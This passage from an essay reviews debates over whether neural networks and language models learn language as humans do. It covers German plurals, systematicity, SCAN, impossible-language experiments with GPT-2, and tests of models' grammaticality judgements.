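In English, the regular past tense is also by far the most common, so a network that prefers common patterns will look as if it knows the rule. German plurals make it easier to tell the difference. German has five main plural endings, and none covers a majority of nouns. The ending -s is rare, at about 4 per cent of nouns, but German speakers use it for surnames, abbreviations and many recent loan words. In 1995 Gary Marcus, Pinker and others argued that -s is the general rule, used when nothing else fits, and that networks would favour the frequent endings instead.

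McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, asked 150 German speakers for the plurals of 24 invented nouns. Half of the nouns rhymed with real words, and half had unusual sounds, like "Bnaupf". They gave the same nouns to 25 copies of an encoder-decoder, which had reached 89 per cent accuracy on real nouns it had not seen. This table gives the percentage of answers with each of three endings:

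| Ending | People, rhyming nouns | People, unusual nouns | Network, rhyming nouns | Network, unusual nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45 | 45 | 68 | 92 |
| -(e)n | 25 | 35 | 6 | 3 |
| -s | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

When a noun sounded strange, people used -(e)n and -s more, while the network relied even more on -e, the most frequent ending for nouns of this kind. Marcus and Pinker had predicted that networks would do this. The results gave less support to their claim about people, because speakers used -s for only 6 per cent of the strange nouns and also used -(e)n more often with them. It isn't clear that German has a single general rule for plurals.

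### New words by analogy

Those experiments used small networks trained only on lists of words. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues studied how GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public, turns adjectives into nouns. In English, these nouns can end in -ity ("availability") or -ness ("selfishness"). Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity and those in -ish take -ness, but those in -ive and -ous vary.

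The researchers invented 50 adjectives with each ending, such as "friquish" and "cormasive". They also fitted two simpler programs to words from GPT-J's training text. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner. The other, an analogy program, stored examples and judged new words by their similarity to them. For -able and -ish, the two programs agreed with GPT-J equally well. The best version of the analogy program matched 69 per cent of GPT-J's choices for -ive and 70 per cent for -ous, while the best version of the rule program matched 66 per cent for both.

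These margins are small, and the one for -ive is not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues' second argument is that GPT-J's predictions were more confident for common nouns than for rare ones, even when the pattern was completely regular. If a rule produced "selfishness" afresh each time, the word's frequency in the training text should not matter. Their conclusion that GPT-J uses no rules for these nouns goes beyond the evidence, since a model could store common words and also have a rule for new ones, just as a person can memorise 12 × 12 and still know how to multiply.

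They also asked 22 English speakers to choose between the endings. The speakers' choices were closest to those of a version of the analogy program that counts each different word once. The language models seemed to count every occurrence, so a few very frequent words could outweigh many rare ones. GPT-4, a much larger model from 2023, agreed with the speakers on 44 per cent of the -ive adjectives and 40 per cent of the -ous adjectives, compared with 63 and 50 per cent for GPT-J. A bigger model can evidently be a worse model of people, which supports the scientific claim. Calling this a lack of flexibility would be strange, though, because "cormasivity" and "cormasiveness" are both acceptable.

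### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In the same year as Pinker and Prince's reply, Fodor and Pylyshyn made a more general argument. It starts from *systematicity*, the fact that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".

A symbol system easily explains why someone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". It builds the first thought from separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, so it already has all the parts for the second. A network can represent "John loves Mary" as a pattern of activity that doesn't contain these parts. Training might give it both thoughts, but its basic design would equally allow it to have only one.

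Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore presented supporters of networks with a dilemma. If a network has no structured symbols, it doesn't explain why minds are systematic. If it has them, it merely *implements* a symbol system, much as a computer chip implements a word processor. Psychologists could then study the symbols and leave the network to neuroscientists. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) quotes the pair's remark that the network's internal states would be "irrelevant for psychological theory".

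Critics have replied that symbol systems don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Aizawa's example of a symbol-processing computer that someone could easily program to accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, concede this but say that it takes an extra restriction, and that a symbol system without one is systematic by default. That seems a fair answer, though it changes the claim from what each kind of system must do to what it does most naturally.

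The dilemma also leaves out networks that follow a rule in most cases but not all. A purely symbolic theory would not predict where such a network breaks the rule, so the network's internal states would still matter to psychology.

### Copying even numbers

Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) gives a simple example of how a network can miss a rule that seems obvious to people. Suppose a network is trained to copy four-digit binary numbers, but all its examples are even numbers, such as 0010 and 1100, which end in 0. People who have seen the same examples expect the odd number 1111 to be copied as 1111, but the network returns 1110.

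The way such networks learn explains the mistake. In the simplest version, each output digit has its own weights, one for each input digit. After each example, a weight changes in proportion to the output digit's error times the input digit's value. The last input digit is always 0 in training, so the weights leading from it never change. The correct last output digit is also always 0 in training, so the network learns to write 0 there. Learning to copy the first three digits doesn't help with the fourth, because the fourth output digit uses different weights.

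Both "copy the number" and "copy three digits and write 0" fit all of the network's examples, and the network's inductive bias is different from ours. Engineers can change that bias by making all four digits share the same weights, so that whatever the network learns about one digit applies to the others. Marcus replies that a network designed this way implements a rule that applies to any digit, which is the second half of the dilemma. Transformers use the same weights at every position in a text, so they have a way around this particular obstacle.

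### Commands that combine familiar words

Lake and Baroni's 2017 paper introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. "Walk twice", for example, becomes WALK WALK. The commands combine four basic verbs ("walk", "run", "look" and "jump") with words such as "twice", "left" and "and".

They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the networks were almost perfect when the division was random, but did very badly when the test required longer sequences of actions than the training examples. The networks also did very badly when "jump" appeared only by itself in training but in combinations such as "jump twice" in the test. The best network got about 1 per cent of these combinations right.

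This resembles Marcus's example. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks had memorised real biases in the training data. "Jump" never occurred with "twice", just as the last digit in Marcus's example was never 1. A person assumes that such gaps are accidental.

Researchers have since raised the scores, some by adding training examples that recombine familiar words and others by changing the network's design. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) surveys these methods. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) report over 99 per cent on every version of SCAN with a transformer of only about 1.2 million weights. But they gave it an explicit store of patterns to apply one step at a time, so a defender of symbols could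 also cite the result as support.

Better training data can also help without any such addition. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) used a version of SCAN and found that networks generalised better when the training data had higher entropy (roughly, when examples were spread more evenly over the possibilities). This suggests that some of the early failures came from unusually lopsided training sets.

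### Learning to be systematic

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to train the missing bias into an ordinary transformer. They gave it a long series of small invented languages, each with its own vocabulary and rules, in which sentences stand for rows of coloured discs. In one language, "dax" might mean a red disc, "fep" a blue one, and "dax blicket" three red discs. After seeing several such examples, the network has to interpret a new sentence such as "fep blicket" (three blue discs). Because "blicket" means something else in the next language, the network can't rely on memorising its meaning and has to learn how to work out meanings from examples.

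Lake and Baroni then compared the network with people, who had no special training. People gave the answer the rules required about 81 per cent of the time, and the network about 82 per cent. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They had also trained this version of the network on people's answers to similar problems, which makes the close match less surprising. Another version, trained only to follow the rules, was meant to be perfectly systematic.

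Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that version on 100 new sentences, using the same rules and examples as Lake and Baroni but varying which words went with which colours. The network was always right on 51 sentences, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one sentence it was right 62 per cent of the time when the new colour was green but only 16 per cent when it was yellow, although a rule for arranging discs should work the same way for every colour.

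Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the number of repetitions. The training languages had words for repeating something between two and eight times. The network could not learn a word for repeating something nine times, or even once, which means copying it. When they trained a new network without any words for four repetitions, it could not reliably learn one either, although it had seen words for three and five. They expect that people would have no trouble with this, but they did not test any people.

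Woydt and colleagues found another weakness in the original study. Apart from the names of the words and colours, 179 of the 200 languages used to check the network had the same combination of rules as one of its 100,000 training languages. The network may have needed only to recognise a familiar combination and work out which word went with which rule. On the three languages where it did worst, it answered 41 to 54 per cent of the questions correctly, and in one it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "three times".

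The training method still taught the network to use a new word correctly from a handful of examples. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) found that the method also works for shapes: a small network trained on movements such as shifting and rotating could carry out combinations of them that it had not seen before. But the network seems to have learned a skill that covers only a certain range of rules and fails abruptly outside it.

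### Whether the critics were wrong

Pinker and Prince predicted that networks without built-in symbols would keep making the mistakes networks made in 1986, and for past tenses they were largely wrong. The German plural results give more support to a narrower claim that Marcus, Pinker and others made in 1995, that networks favour frequent patterns where people do not.

Fodor and Pylyshyn are harder to refute because they always allowed that a network could implement a symbol system, so however well a network does, they can reply that it must contain symbols. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations, which can be established only by examining the inside of the network. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) offers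 a measure of such structure that predicted how well transformers would handle new combinations. Training them to score higher on this measure improved their performance. This suggests, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect, that networks generalise better when they come closer to representing a whole in terms of its parts.

But if ordinary training can produce symbols, that is an important discovery and not "mere" implementation. It would mean that a learner can acquire structured thought without starting with it, which would weaken the case that children are born with it. Woydt and colleagues say that a single systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would. Lake and Baroni's method does not yet produce them reliably.

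The network's mistakes are better explained by the lack of a general rule than by a failure to apply one. Chomsky explains people's mistakes as failures of performance, not competence, which works for a person who loses track of a long sentence. But limited memory would make it harder to repeat something twice than once, and the network failed to repeat something once after managing to repeat it twice.

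The dilemma still has little force against engineers. A network that merely implements a symbol system would be as flexible as the symbol system, and engineers wouldn't mind if its workings were of no interest to psychologists. A network that lacks rules is a more serious worry, because it may fail without warning on cases slightly outside its training. The clearest examples come from small networks trained on a single task, but GPT-4, with no special training, also solved only 58 per cent of Lake and Baroni's problems in 2023. But engineers don't have to put every rule into the weights. A language model that can write and run a short program can repeat a word nine or nine thousand times by leaving the counting to an ordinary computer, which is a symbol system of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

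## Experiments with languages humans supposedly cannot learn

Pinker and Prince complained that the 1986 past-tense network could learn patterns that no language has. Chomsky and colleagues made much the same complaint about language models in 2023. They wrote that, unlike people, programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility".

If that is true, a model's success with English is little evidence of how people learn English. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) don't accept this reasoning, but they illustrate it in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* with Ptolemy's epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles. Ptolemy used them to describe the paths of the planets. Enough epicycles can reproduce almost any path, so their fit to the real paths doesn't explain why planets move as they do.

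The complaint is that people cannot acquire certain *impossible languages* in the normal way, while language models learn them as easily as real languages. There was little evidence for the claim about models in 2023. According to Bowers and Mitchell, the essay linked to a single experiment, which they had published themselves in 2020. They had trained recurrent networks, an older type than ChatGPT's transformer, on unnatural text such as reversed sentences, and the networks still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects.

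### A rule that counts words

The usual example of an impossible rule is one that puts a negative word after the third word of a sentence, whatever the sentence is. In English, with "no" as the negative word, it would work like this:

| Statement | Denial |
|---|---|
| Mary likes fresh bread | Mary likes fresh no bread |
| The tall girl sings | The tall girl no sings |
| The dog in the corner barks | The dog in no the corner barks |

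Anyone who can count to three can follow this rule, but it puts "no" inside the object in the first sentence, before the verb in the second and in the middle of "in the corner" in the third. The position of "no" doesn't depend on phrases at all, so the rule is the opposite of structure-dependent.

No known language has a rule like this. On Chomsky's view, that is because no child could develop one. But languages might also lack such rules because they are inconvenient, since this one often separates "no" from the words it applies to. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) accepts that counting rules are absent from natural languages, but points out that linguists have no solid theory of what is impossible. Researchers have to teach people such a rule to find out whether they can learn it, and the experiments have used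 adults because nobody could ethically bring up a child on an invented language.

### Adults who tried to learn impossible rules

In *Learning the impossible*, Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993) describe teaching new languages to Christopher, a 31-year-old man who lived in an institution because he couldn't look after himself. He scored between 40 and 75 on several tests of non-verbal intelligence but could translate unfamiliar passages from about sixteen languages.

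Smith and colleagues thought that Christopher had an intact or even enhanced language faculty and poor general reasoning. If so, he should do well with a real language and badly with impossible rules, whereas other people might solve impossible rules as puzzles. The researchers taught him Berber, a North African language, and then Epun, which they had invented. Epun had many ordinary features, but also some that they believed to be impossible:

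- It has no word for "not". To deny a sentence, the speaker moves the verb in front of the subject.
- In the past tense, the object moves to the front of the sentence.
- To emphasise a sentence, the speaker adds the ending *-nog* to its third word.

The first two rules refer to parts of the sentence, and only the third requires counting words. Four first-year linguistics students did the same exercises for comparison.

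Christopher made a promising start with Berber. In his first test on Epun's past tense, he got the word order wrong in all six sentences that had an object. He also got five of eight negative sentences wrong, though he later began to master the negative. The students made no mistakes with the negative, and only one of them had much trouble with the past tense. Smith and colleagues had expected the results so far.

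The counting rule was a surprise because the students failed too. They said that *-nog* had baffled them and that they had tried many ideas about which kind of word it attached to. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who knew less linguistics might have done better, because they would have been more willing to try a simple logical rule. So although the experiment found that counting rules are hard to discover, it didn't find the predicted difference between a language faculty and general reasoning.

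Even where Christopher and the students differed, there are other possible explanations. Christopher was studying Greek at the time, and Smith and colleagues think that Greek, which puts negation first, may have given him a model for Epun's negative. Nothing in his other languages resembled Epun's past tense, so perhaps he had trouble with unfamiliar rules in general. With only five people, the researchers could not make statistically meaningful comparisons.

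In *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003) compared brain activity as German speakers learned real rules of Italian or Japanese and invented rules that used the same vocabulary. One invented rule placed the negative after the third word. As the volunteers learned the real rules, activity increased in Broca's area, a region at the front of the left side of the brain that is important for language. It did not increase in the same way for the invented rules. The results were similar for Italian and Japanese, even though Japanese grammar is very different from German.

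Each of the two experiments had only about a dozen participants, all adults who already had a language. They also got better at the invented rules, presumably by some other means, so the study is evidence that the brain handles the two kinds of rule differently, but not that people can't learn counting rules. The difference could also partly reflect familiarity, because the participants had encountered real grammar all their lives but probably never a rule that counts words.

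So "impossible" is too strong a word for what these experiments found. Smith and colleagues themselves cautioned that a construction that seems impossible now may later turn out to be commonplace, and mentioned the 1970s debate over whether any language puts the object first.

### Twelve altered versions of English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues ran the first large test of the claim about machines in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They made twelve impossible versions of English by altering every sentence in the BabyLM challenge text according to a rule. They also made three control versions that were normal or nearly normal.

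The table describes the main types. Its examples alter the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" and treat each word as one unit, but the experiment mostly moved tokens, which can be parts of words.

| Type | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for each sentence | very He bookshelf his cleans messy |
| Shuffle by length | One fixed scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | messy his He bookshelf very cleans |
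| Local shuffle | One fixed scrambled order within each group of 3, 5 or 10 units | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Even-odd | Every second unit first, then the others | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
| Partial reversal | A marker, R, at a random point, and everything after it backwards | He cleans his R bookshelf messy very |
| Full reversal | The whole sentence backwards, including the marker | bookshelf messy very R his cleans He |
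| Hop | The verb's ending replaced by a marker four units later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

In the hop languages, the marker S stands for a singular verb and P for a plural one. The marker comes four tokens after the verb in one hop language and four words after it in the other. In the control version, the marker comes right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf", which is close to English.

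For each language, Kallini and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-2 small, a transformer with about 124 million weights, starting each from different random weights. At intervals during training, they tested the copies on 10,000 new sentences in the same language and measured *perplexity*, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model always choosing between 20 equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 20.

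Clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the shuffles by length and then the local shuffles, which were easier when the groups were smaller. Normal English was easier than any of the shuffles throughout training. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the hop languages differed only slightly from theirs.

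### What the differences mean

Some of these results are weak evidence of the network's preferences. Six different words can appear in 720 orders. If each order is equally likely, no learner can predict which one will occur, and this adds about 9.5 bits of uncertainty to the sentence. The random shuffle would therefore have a higher perplexity even for a perfect learner.

Each sentence in reversed English is as common as its mirror image in English, so a perfect learner would predict the two languages equally well overall. The same is true of any reversible scrambling of English. If a network does worse on such a language, the reason must lie in the network and how it learns. Kallini's networks did only slightly worse on reversed English.

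The shuffles by length also leave a perfect learner's predictions as good as before, but they are much harder to learn because the learner has to find a separate order for each sentence length. Bowers and Mitchell say that this is like learning many random languages instead of one, and that any theory would predict it to be slow. They seem right, so the difficulty of these shuffles doesn't show that the network shares our preferences.

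Perplexity is an average over all words, but the rule in the hop languages affects only the markers, so Kallini and colleagues also measured the *surprisal* of each marker. Surprisal is higher the less probable the network rated the marker. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. The markers' surprisal was lowest for the control network, higher for the network that counted tokens, and highest for the one that counted words. The control network also responded most strongly when a marker was missing, but the other two networks had also learned, less well, where to expect one.

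In a third experiment, the researchers looked at how the networks did this. They gave a network the beginning of a sentence with a singular subject and then the same beginning with a plural subject. To find where the network kept the information about number, they copied part of its internal activity from the second run into the first and checked whether the network now predicted the plural marker. In all three languages, the information was at the subject up to about the third layer and then moved to the last token before the marker. The networks found the same solution whether the rule was natural or not, although the control network mastered it sooner.

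Taken literally, "equal facility" is wrong for this network and these languages, because every altered version was harder for the network to learn than its control. But the network did learn the counting rules, while Smith's four students did not. The comparison is unfair to the students, who had only a few hours of exercises, but the network's result makes it hard to argue that it cannot learn such rules.

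### Whether the test was about counting

Hunter (2024) raised a serious objection to the hop experiment in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. Linguists claim that when a rule connects words that are some distance apart, human languages define the connection by phrases, never by counting. In the experiment's control language, the marker doesn't move at all, so the network may have done better there because it had one fewer rule to learn. A fair test would compare two rules that both move the marker away from the verb, one by counting and the other by phrases.

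Hunter suggests comparing the counting language with one that puts the marker after the verb's object:

| Marker after four words | Marker after the object |
|---|---|
| He clean his very messy bookshelf S | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

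The two rules give the same result for the first sentence. For the others, a learner with a human preference for phrases should find the right-hand column easier. Hunter admits that this test would be hard to do, partly because linguists disagree about how to divide some sentences into phrases. The rule in the right-hand column may also itself be one that no human language could have.

Hunter is right about the hop languages, and his point shows that the original claim left a lot open. Kallini and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 learns possible and impossible languages equally well, and on their examples it doesn't. But a network could learn English more easily for reasons unrelated to phrases. Hunter doesn't predict how a language model would do on his test.

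*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* adds that Kallini and colleagues' ranking of their languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary, because they do not base it on how many rules of grammar each language breaks. Kallini and colleagues concede that there is no agreed definition of an impossible language and invite critics to propose better examples.

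### Tests on other languages and texts

English might be unusually easy for GPT-2, so several groups have repeated the experiment with other languages. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues tested 12 languages from four families. GPT-2 small usually learned a real language more easily than its altered versions. But when the researchers compared all the real and impossible languages on one scale, the two groups overlapped.

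An invented example may help to show how these questions differ. Suppose a network has a perplexity of 20 on real Italian and 25 on altered Italian, and 40 on real Finnish and 45 on altered Finnish. Each real language is easier than its altered version, but altered Italian is easier than real Finnish, so no single threshold of difficulty separates possible languages from impossible ones. For a learner with Chomsky's universal grammar, there should be such a threshold, because it could learn all the real languages and none of the impossible ones.

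*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports a worse result for the networks. It measured difficulty by each network's lowest perplexity and its perplexity over the whole of training. Each real language was about as hard as its own altered versions, and some altered versions were easier. So Kallini's result for English doesn't hold for every language. The overlap in perplexity between all the real and all the impossible languages is weaker evidence, because perplexity also depends on how a language forms its words and how the program divides them into tokens, neither of which makes a language impossible.

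Bowers and Mitchell mention other cases in which networks did well. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) found that networks handled partly reversed sentences without difficulty. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Michael Ramscar and Bradley Love reported that models trained on backward scientific text performed as well as models trained on the normal version. A 2025 study of languages that are unlikely rather than impossible had mixed results, and according to the paper, errors in creating the altered text might explain some of them.

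*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found much larger differences. Its hypothesis was that GPT-2 small would learn altered English as well as normal English, but the final *loss* (average prediction error) was 0.83 for normal English, 1.81 for reversed English, and 1.63 for a language with "parity negation", in which negation depends on whether a count is odd or even. Reversed English had been only slightly harder than normal English for Kallini's networks. The later study may have used much less training or less varied text. In the usual units, a loss of 0.83 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.3, which is surprisingly low for ordinary English prose.

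How easily GPT-2 learns an altered language depends on the alteration, the original language and perhaps the amount of training. It learns some languages more easily than others, but those it learns well include some that linguists consider impossible.

### Which preferences the networks have

Futrell and Mahowald, who were also among Kallini's co-authors, think that the networks' preferences partly match ours. They describe two of these preferences.

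One is for *information locality*, meaning that words that help predict each other are close together. People say "big brown box" rather than "brown big box", and Futrell and Mahowald suggest this is because "brown" helps predict "box" more than "big" does. A model that predicts one token at a time from the previous ones also does better when the useful words are nearby. This would explain why Kallini's local shuffles became harder as the groups became larger, since larger groups can put related words further apart.

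The other preference is for rules with low *sensitivity*. A rule is sensitive if small changes to its input often change its output. An extreme case is checking whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, because changing any digit changes the answer. A transformer can represent such a rule, but only with weights so exact that a slight change produces a different rule. Training adjusts weights gradually, so it is unlikely to find them. Human languages also seem to lack such rules. No known language requires words to contain an odd number of a certain sound, and people struggle to work out whether someone who is "not not not not not not wearing a tie" is wearing one.

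Bowers and Mitchell replied to Futrell and Mahowald in a November 2025 comment. They argue that a network's failure to learn some impossible languages is unsurprising, because no learner can be equally good at all languages. But if a network can learn a language that people cannot, they argue, it is a bad model of people. They conclude that language models learn as one would expect of systems without human-like innate biases.

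The first part of this argument goes a little too far. A network must fail somewhere, but it didn't have to fail on the altered languages rather than the real ones. If what networks learn easily were unrelated to what humans learn easily, altered languages should be easier for networks than real ones about half the time, at least when the alteration could be undone and added no complicated new rules. English was consistently easier in Kallini's experiments. But the researchers designed the altered languages to be unnatural in ways that often separate related words, so a bias toward learning relations between nearby words would be enough to produce that result.

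Such a preference does not explain why people have no counting rules. In Hunter's last example, the marker comes four words after the verb under the counting rule and five words after it under the phrase rule. With a longer object, the phrase rule would put it further away still. A learner that preferred only short distances might therefore find the impossible counting rule easier. Showing that a network shares the preference Chomsky had in mind would require Hunter's comparison or something like it.

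Bowers and Mitchell's second point is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on evidence about what humans can learn. A child very likely would not grow up speaking English backwards. But the experiments with adults do not show exactly which rules people cannot learn, and researchers have given networks far more practice with impossible languages than they have given any person. Still, if networks easily learn rules that have never appeared in any of the world's thousands of languages, they do not explain why those rules are missing. A language model is at best an incomplete theory of human language.

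### Learning more than people can

Suppose Chomsky and colleagues were right, and a language model learned to put "no" after the third word as easily as it learned English. That would support the scientific claim, because the model would lack a limit that the human mind has. But it would not make the model less flexible. A machine that can learn both English and Epun can handle every situation that a machine limited to English can, and some others.

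People can go beyond these limits too. Smith and colleagues understood the rule for *-nog*, since they invented it. Poets count syllables, and someone who knows a simple code can find a hidden message by reading every third word of a letter. If there are limits on the languages a child can acquire, they belong to the language faculty and not to the mind as a whole. It would be odd to call a machine unintelligent because it lacks limits that people get around by using the rest of their intelligence.

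The essay concludes more broadly that programs like ChatGPT "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". But a system that learns two things equally easily may still be able to tell them apart. A historian of astronomy can learn to predict eclipses by Ptolemy's method and still know that his account of the planets is wrong. Intelligence depends on preferring the better theory when the evidence is available, not on being unable to learn the worse one.

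Engineers have more reason to worry about the results in which the networks behave like people. A bank card number contains a check digit, so changing any single digit makes the number invalid. A network that avoids rules this sensitive to single changes will have difficulty learning such a rule. A preference for nearby words may also cause trouble with a contract in which a definition on the first page changes the meaning of a clause on the fortieth. These biases limit what a network learns easily, whereas the essay's objection is that the models learn too much.

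The ability to learn impossible languages could still matter to engineers, because a learner that rules them out may need fewer examples to learn a real one. But ruling out grammars that count words would not reduce the number of examples needed to learn new tasks other than languages.

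## Tests of what finished language models know about language

What a network knows about a language after training is a separate question from how easily it learns the language. In their 2023 essay, Chomsky and his co-authors offered the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" as a test of finished models.

### A sentence with two silent parts

"John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" means that John won't talk to Bill. Removing "Bill" gives "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that John is too stubborn for other people to talk to him. The sentence leaves out both "other people" and "him", so the listener has to supply them.

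Chomsky and colleagues wrote that programs like ChatGPT "may well" take the sentence to mean that John will not talk to someone or other. They thought an analogy might mislead a program. "John ate" is like "John ate an apple" except that it doesn't specify what John ate. A program that assumed the two sentences about stubbornness were related in the same way would arrive at this misreading.

Linguists explain the correct reading by a gap after the last "to", like the gap after "devoured" in "what the lion devoured". Fong's lecture slides, *Generative AI and Language Understanding*, discuss an older pair with the same difficulty, "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please". The sentences look alike, but in the first someone pleases John, and in the second John pleases someone. The gap can be some distance from the subject, as in "This sofa is too heavy to ask anyone to lift". But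 nobody says "This sofa is too heavy to thank anyone who lifted", because the gap is then inside an island. The analogy with "John ate" doesn't explain any of these facts.

On the day the essay appeared, a user of the forum MetaFilter asked ChatGPT what the sentence means and pasted the reply into the thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT answered that John is unwilling to listen to others and is difficult or impossible to communicate with, which fits the correct reading. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI at the time, complained that Chomsky and his co-authors had never checked their prediction. He tried the sentence and reported that ChatGPT could use context to distinguish a whole sentence from a fragment, which doesn't test whether it correctly interprets who talks to whom.

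Two informal trials are weak evidence. Chomsky had used the sentence in his books for decades, so ChatGPT's training data may have included both the sentence and its explanation. New sentences of the same form, such as "The nurse was too tired to sing to", would make a better test. But the essay offered this sentence as an example of what a program cannot learn from data alone, and the only recorded attempt that week to check its meaning contradicted the prediction.

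### Asking models outright

Linguists usually find out what people know about grammar by asking them whether sentences sound right. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, did the same with three OpenAI models between November 2022 and February 2023. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight points of grammar, such as the order of adjectives. One ungrammatical sentence began "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" but lacked a verb saying what the athlete had done with the trophy.

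The researchers asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence. They also asked 80 English speakers, each of whom judged the sentences for one of the eight points. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. The other two are calculated from them, which is possible because exactly half of the sentences were grammatical.

| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
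|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59% | 60% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 56% | 89% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 75% | 82% | 32% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models also answered inconsistently, giving the less common of their two answers 1.84 times in ten on average, compared with about 3.8 for coin tosses. Dentella and colleagues report that people's judgements contrasted starkly with the models' answers, and conclude that there is no reason yet to treat such models as theories of human language.

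### Reading probabilities instead

Jennifer Hu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024). They compared the probabilities that models assign to sentences instead of prompting the models for judgments.

Chomsky argued in 1957 that probability was no guide to grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, while "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is ungrammatical. Presumably nobody had ever said either, so he thought any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English. This is true of a model that only counts whole sentences. But a model can also learn which kinds of word tend to follow which, and in 2000 Fernando Pereira showed that a simple model of this sort gave the first sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the second.

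The probability a language model assigns to a sentence depends on more than whether the sentence is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of "Snails died the old", to which the language model GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. The grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" gets 2⁻⁵⁵, 64 times less, because its words are rarer. Researchers therefore compare the probabilities of sentences that differ as little as possible except in grammar.

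A language model's score on a grammar test depends on which probabilities the researcher compares, even when the model's knowledge of grammar is the same. After beginnings like "The key to the cabinets", GPT-2 gave "is" a higher probability than "are" in 79 per cent of the cases that Futrell and Mahowald report. After plural subjects, it always gave "are" the higher probability. People get 85 per cent of such sentences right. But GPT-2 always gave "is" a higher probability after a singular subject than after a plural one.

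A model's answer to Dentella's question depends on the probability it assigns to the word "yes" after the question, not the probability it assigns to the sentence. A tendency to say "yes" can therefore hide what the model knows, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The figures in the table imply that text-davinci-003 said "yes" to about 95 per cent of the grammatical sentences and 84 per cent of the ungrammatical ones, so its answers would barely separate the two even without the bias.

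A more likely explanation is that the question also requires the model to connect the phrase "grammatically correct" with the probabilities it assigns to words, and predicting text gives it little practice at this. A four-year-old who speaks well might do just as badly on the question. In Chomsky's terms, the model might have the competence but fail in performance.

Dentella and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* that if models have human-like knowledge of language, a task that suits humans should suit models too. It seems inconsistent to call the models human-like because their probabilities match our judgements and then to excuse them from the task that produced those judgements. They call this a "human-like paradox". They add that people, not models, interpret a low probability as a sign of bad grammar.

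This is a good reason to give people and models the same task, such as choosing between two sentences, but the probabilities are still relevant. Chomsky holds that children know rules they cannot state, and a preference for well-formed sentences is closer to that kind of knowledge than an answer to a question about grammar. But knowledge that a model cannot apply is of little value to someone who relies on its answers. The problem has also appeared outside grammar and in later models. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question about how to interpret a legal text could lead models to completely different conclusions.

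### Models that do a linguist's work

Chomsky and colleagues based their prediction about John on the premise that these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". Gašper Beguš and colleagues tested this by giving models problems of the kind linguists set their students, such as drawing a tree diagram of a sentence's phrases or finding its possible meanings. They found that GPT-4 could recognise ambiguities and correct mistakes in its own analyses. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better than earlier models at drawing trees. It also built sentences with nested clauses without being told to, which Beguš and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned grammatical structure and not just which words often occur together.

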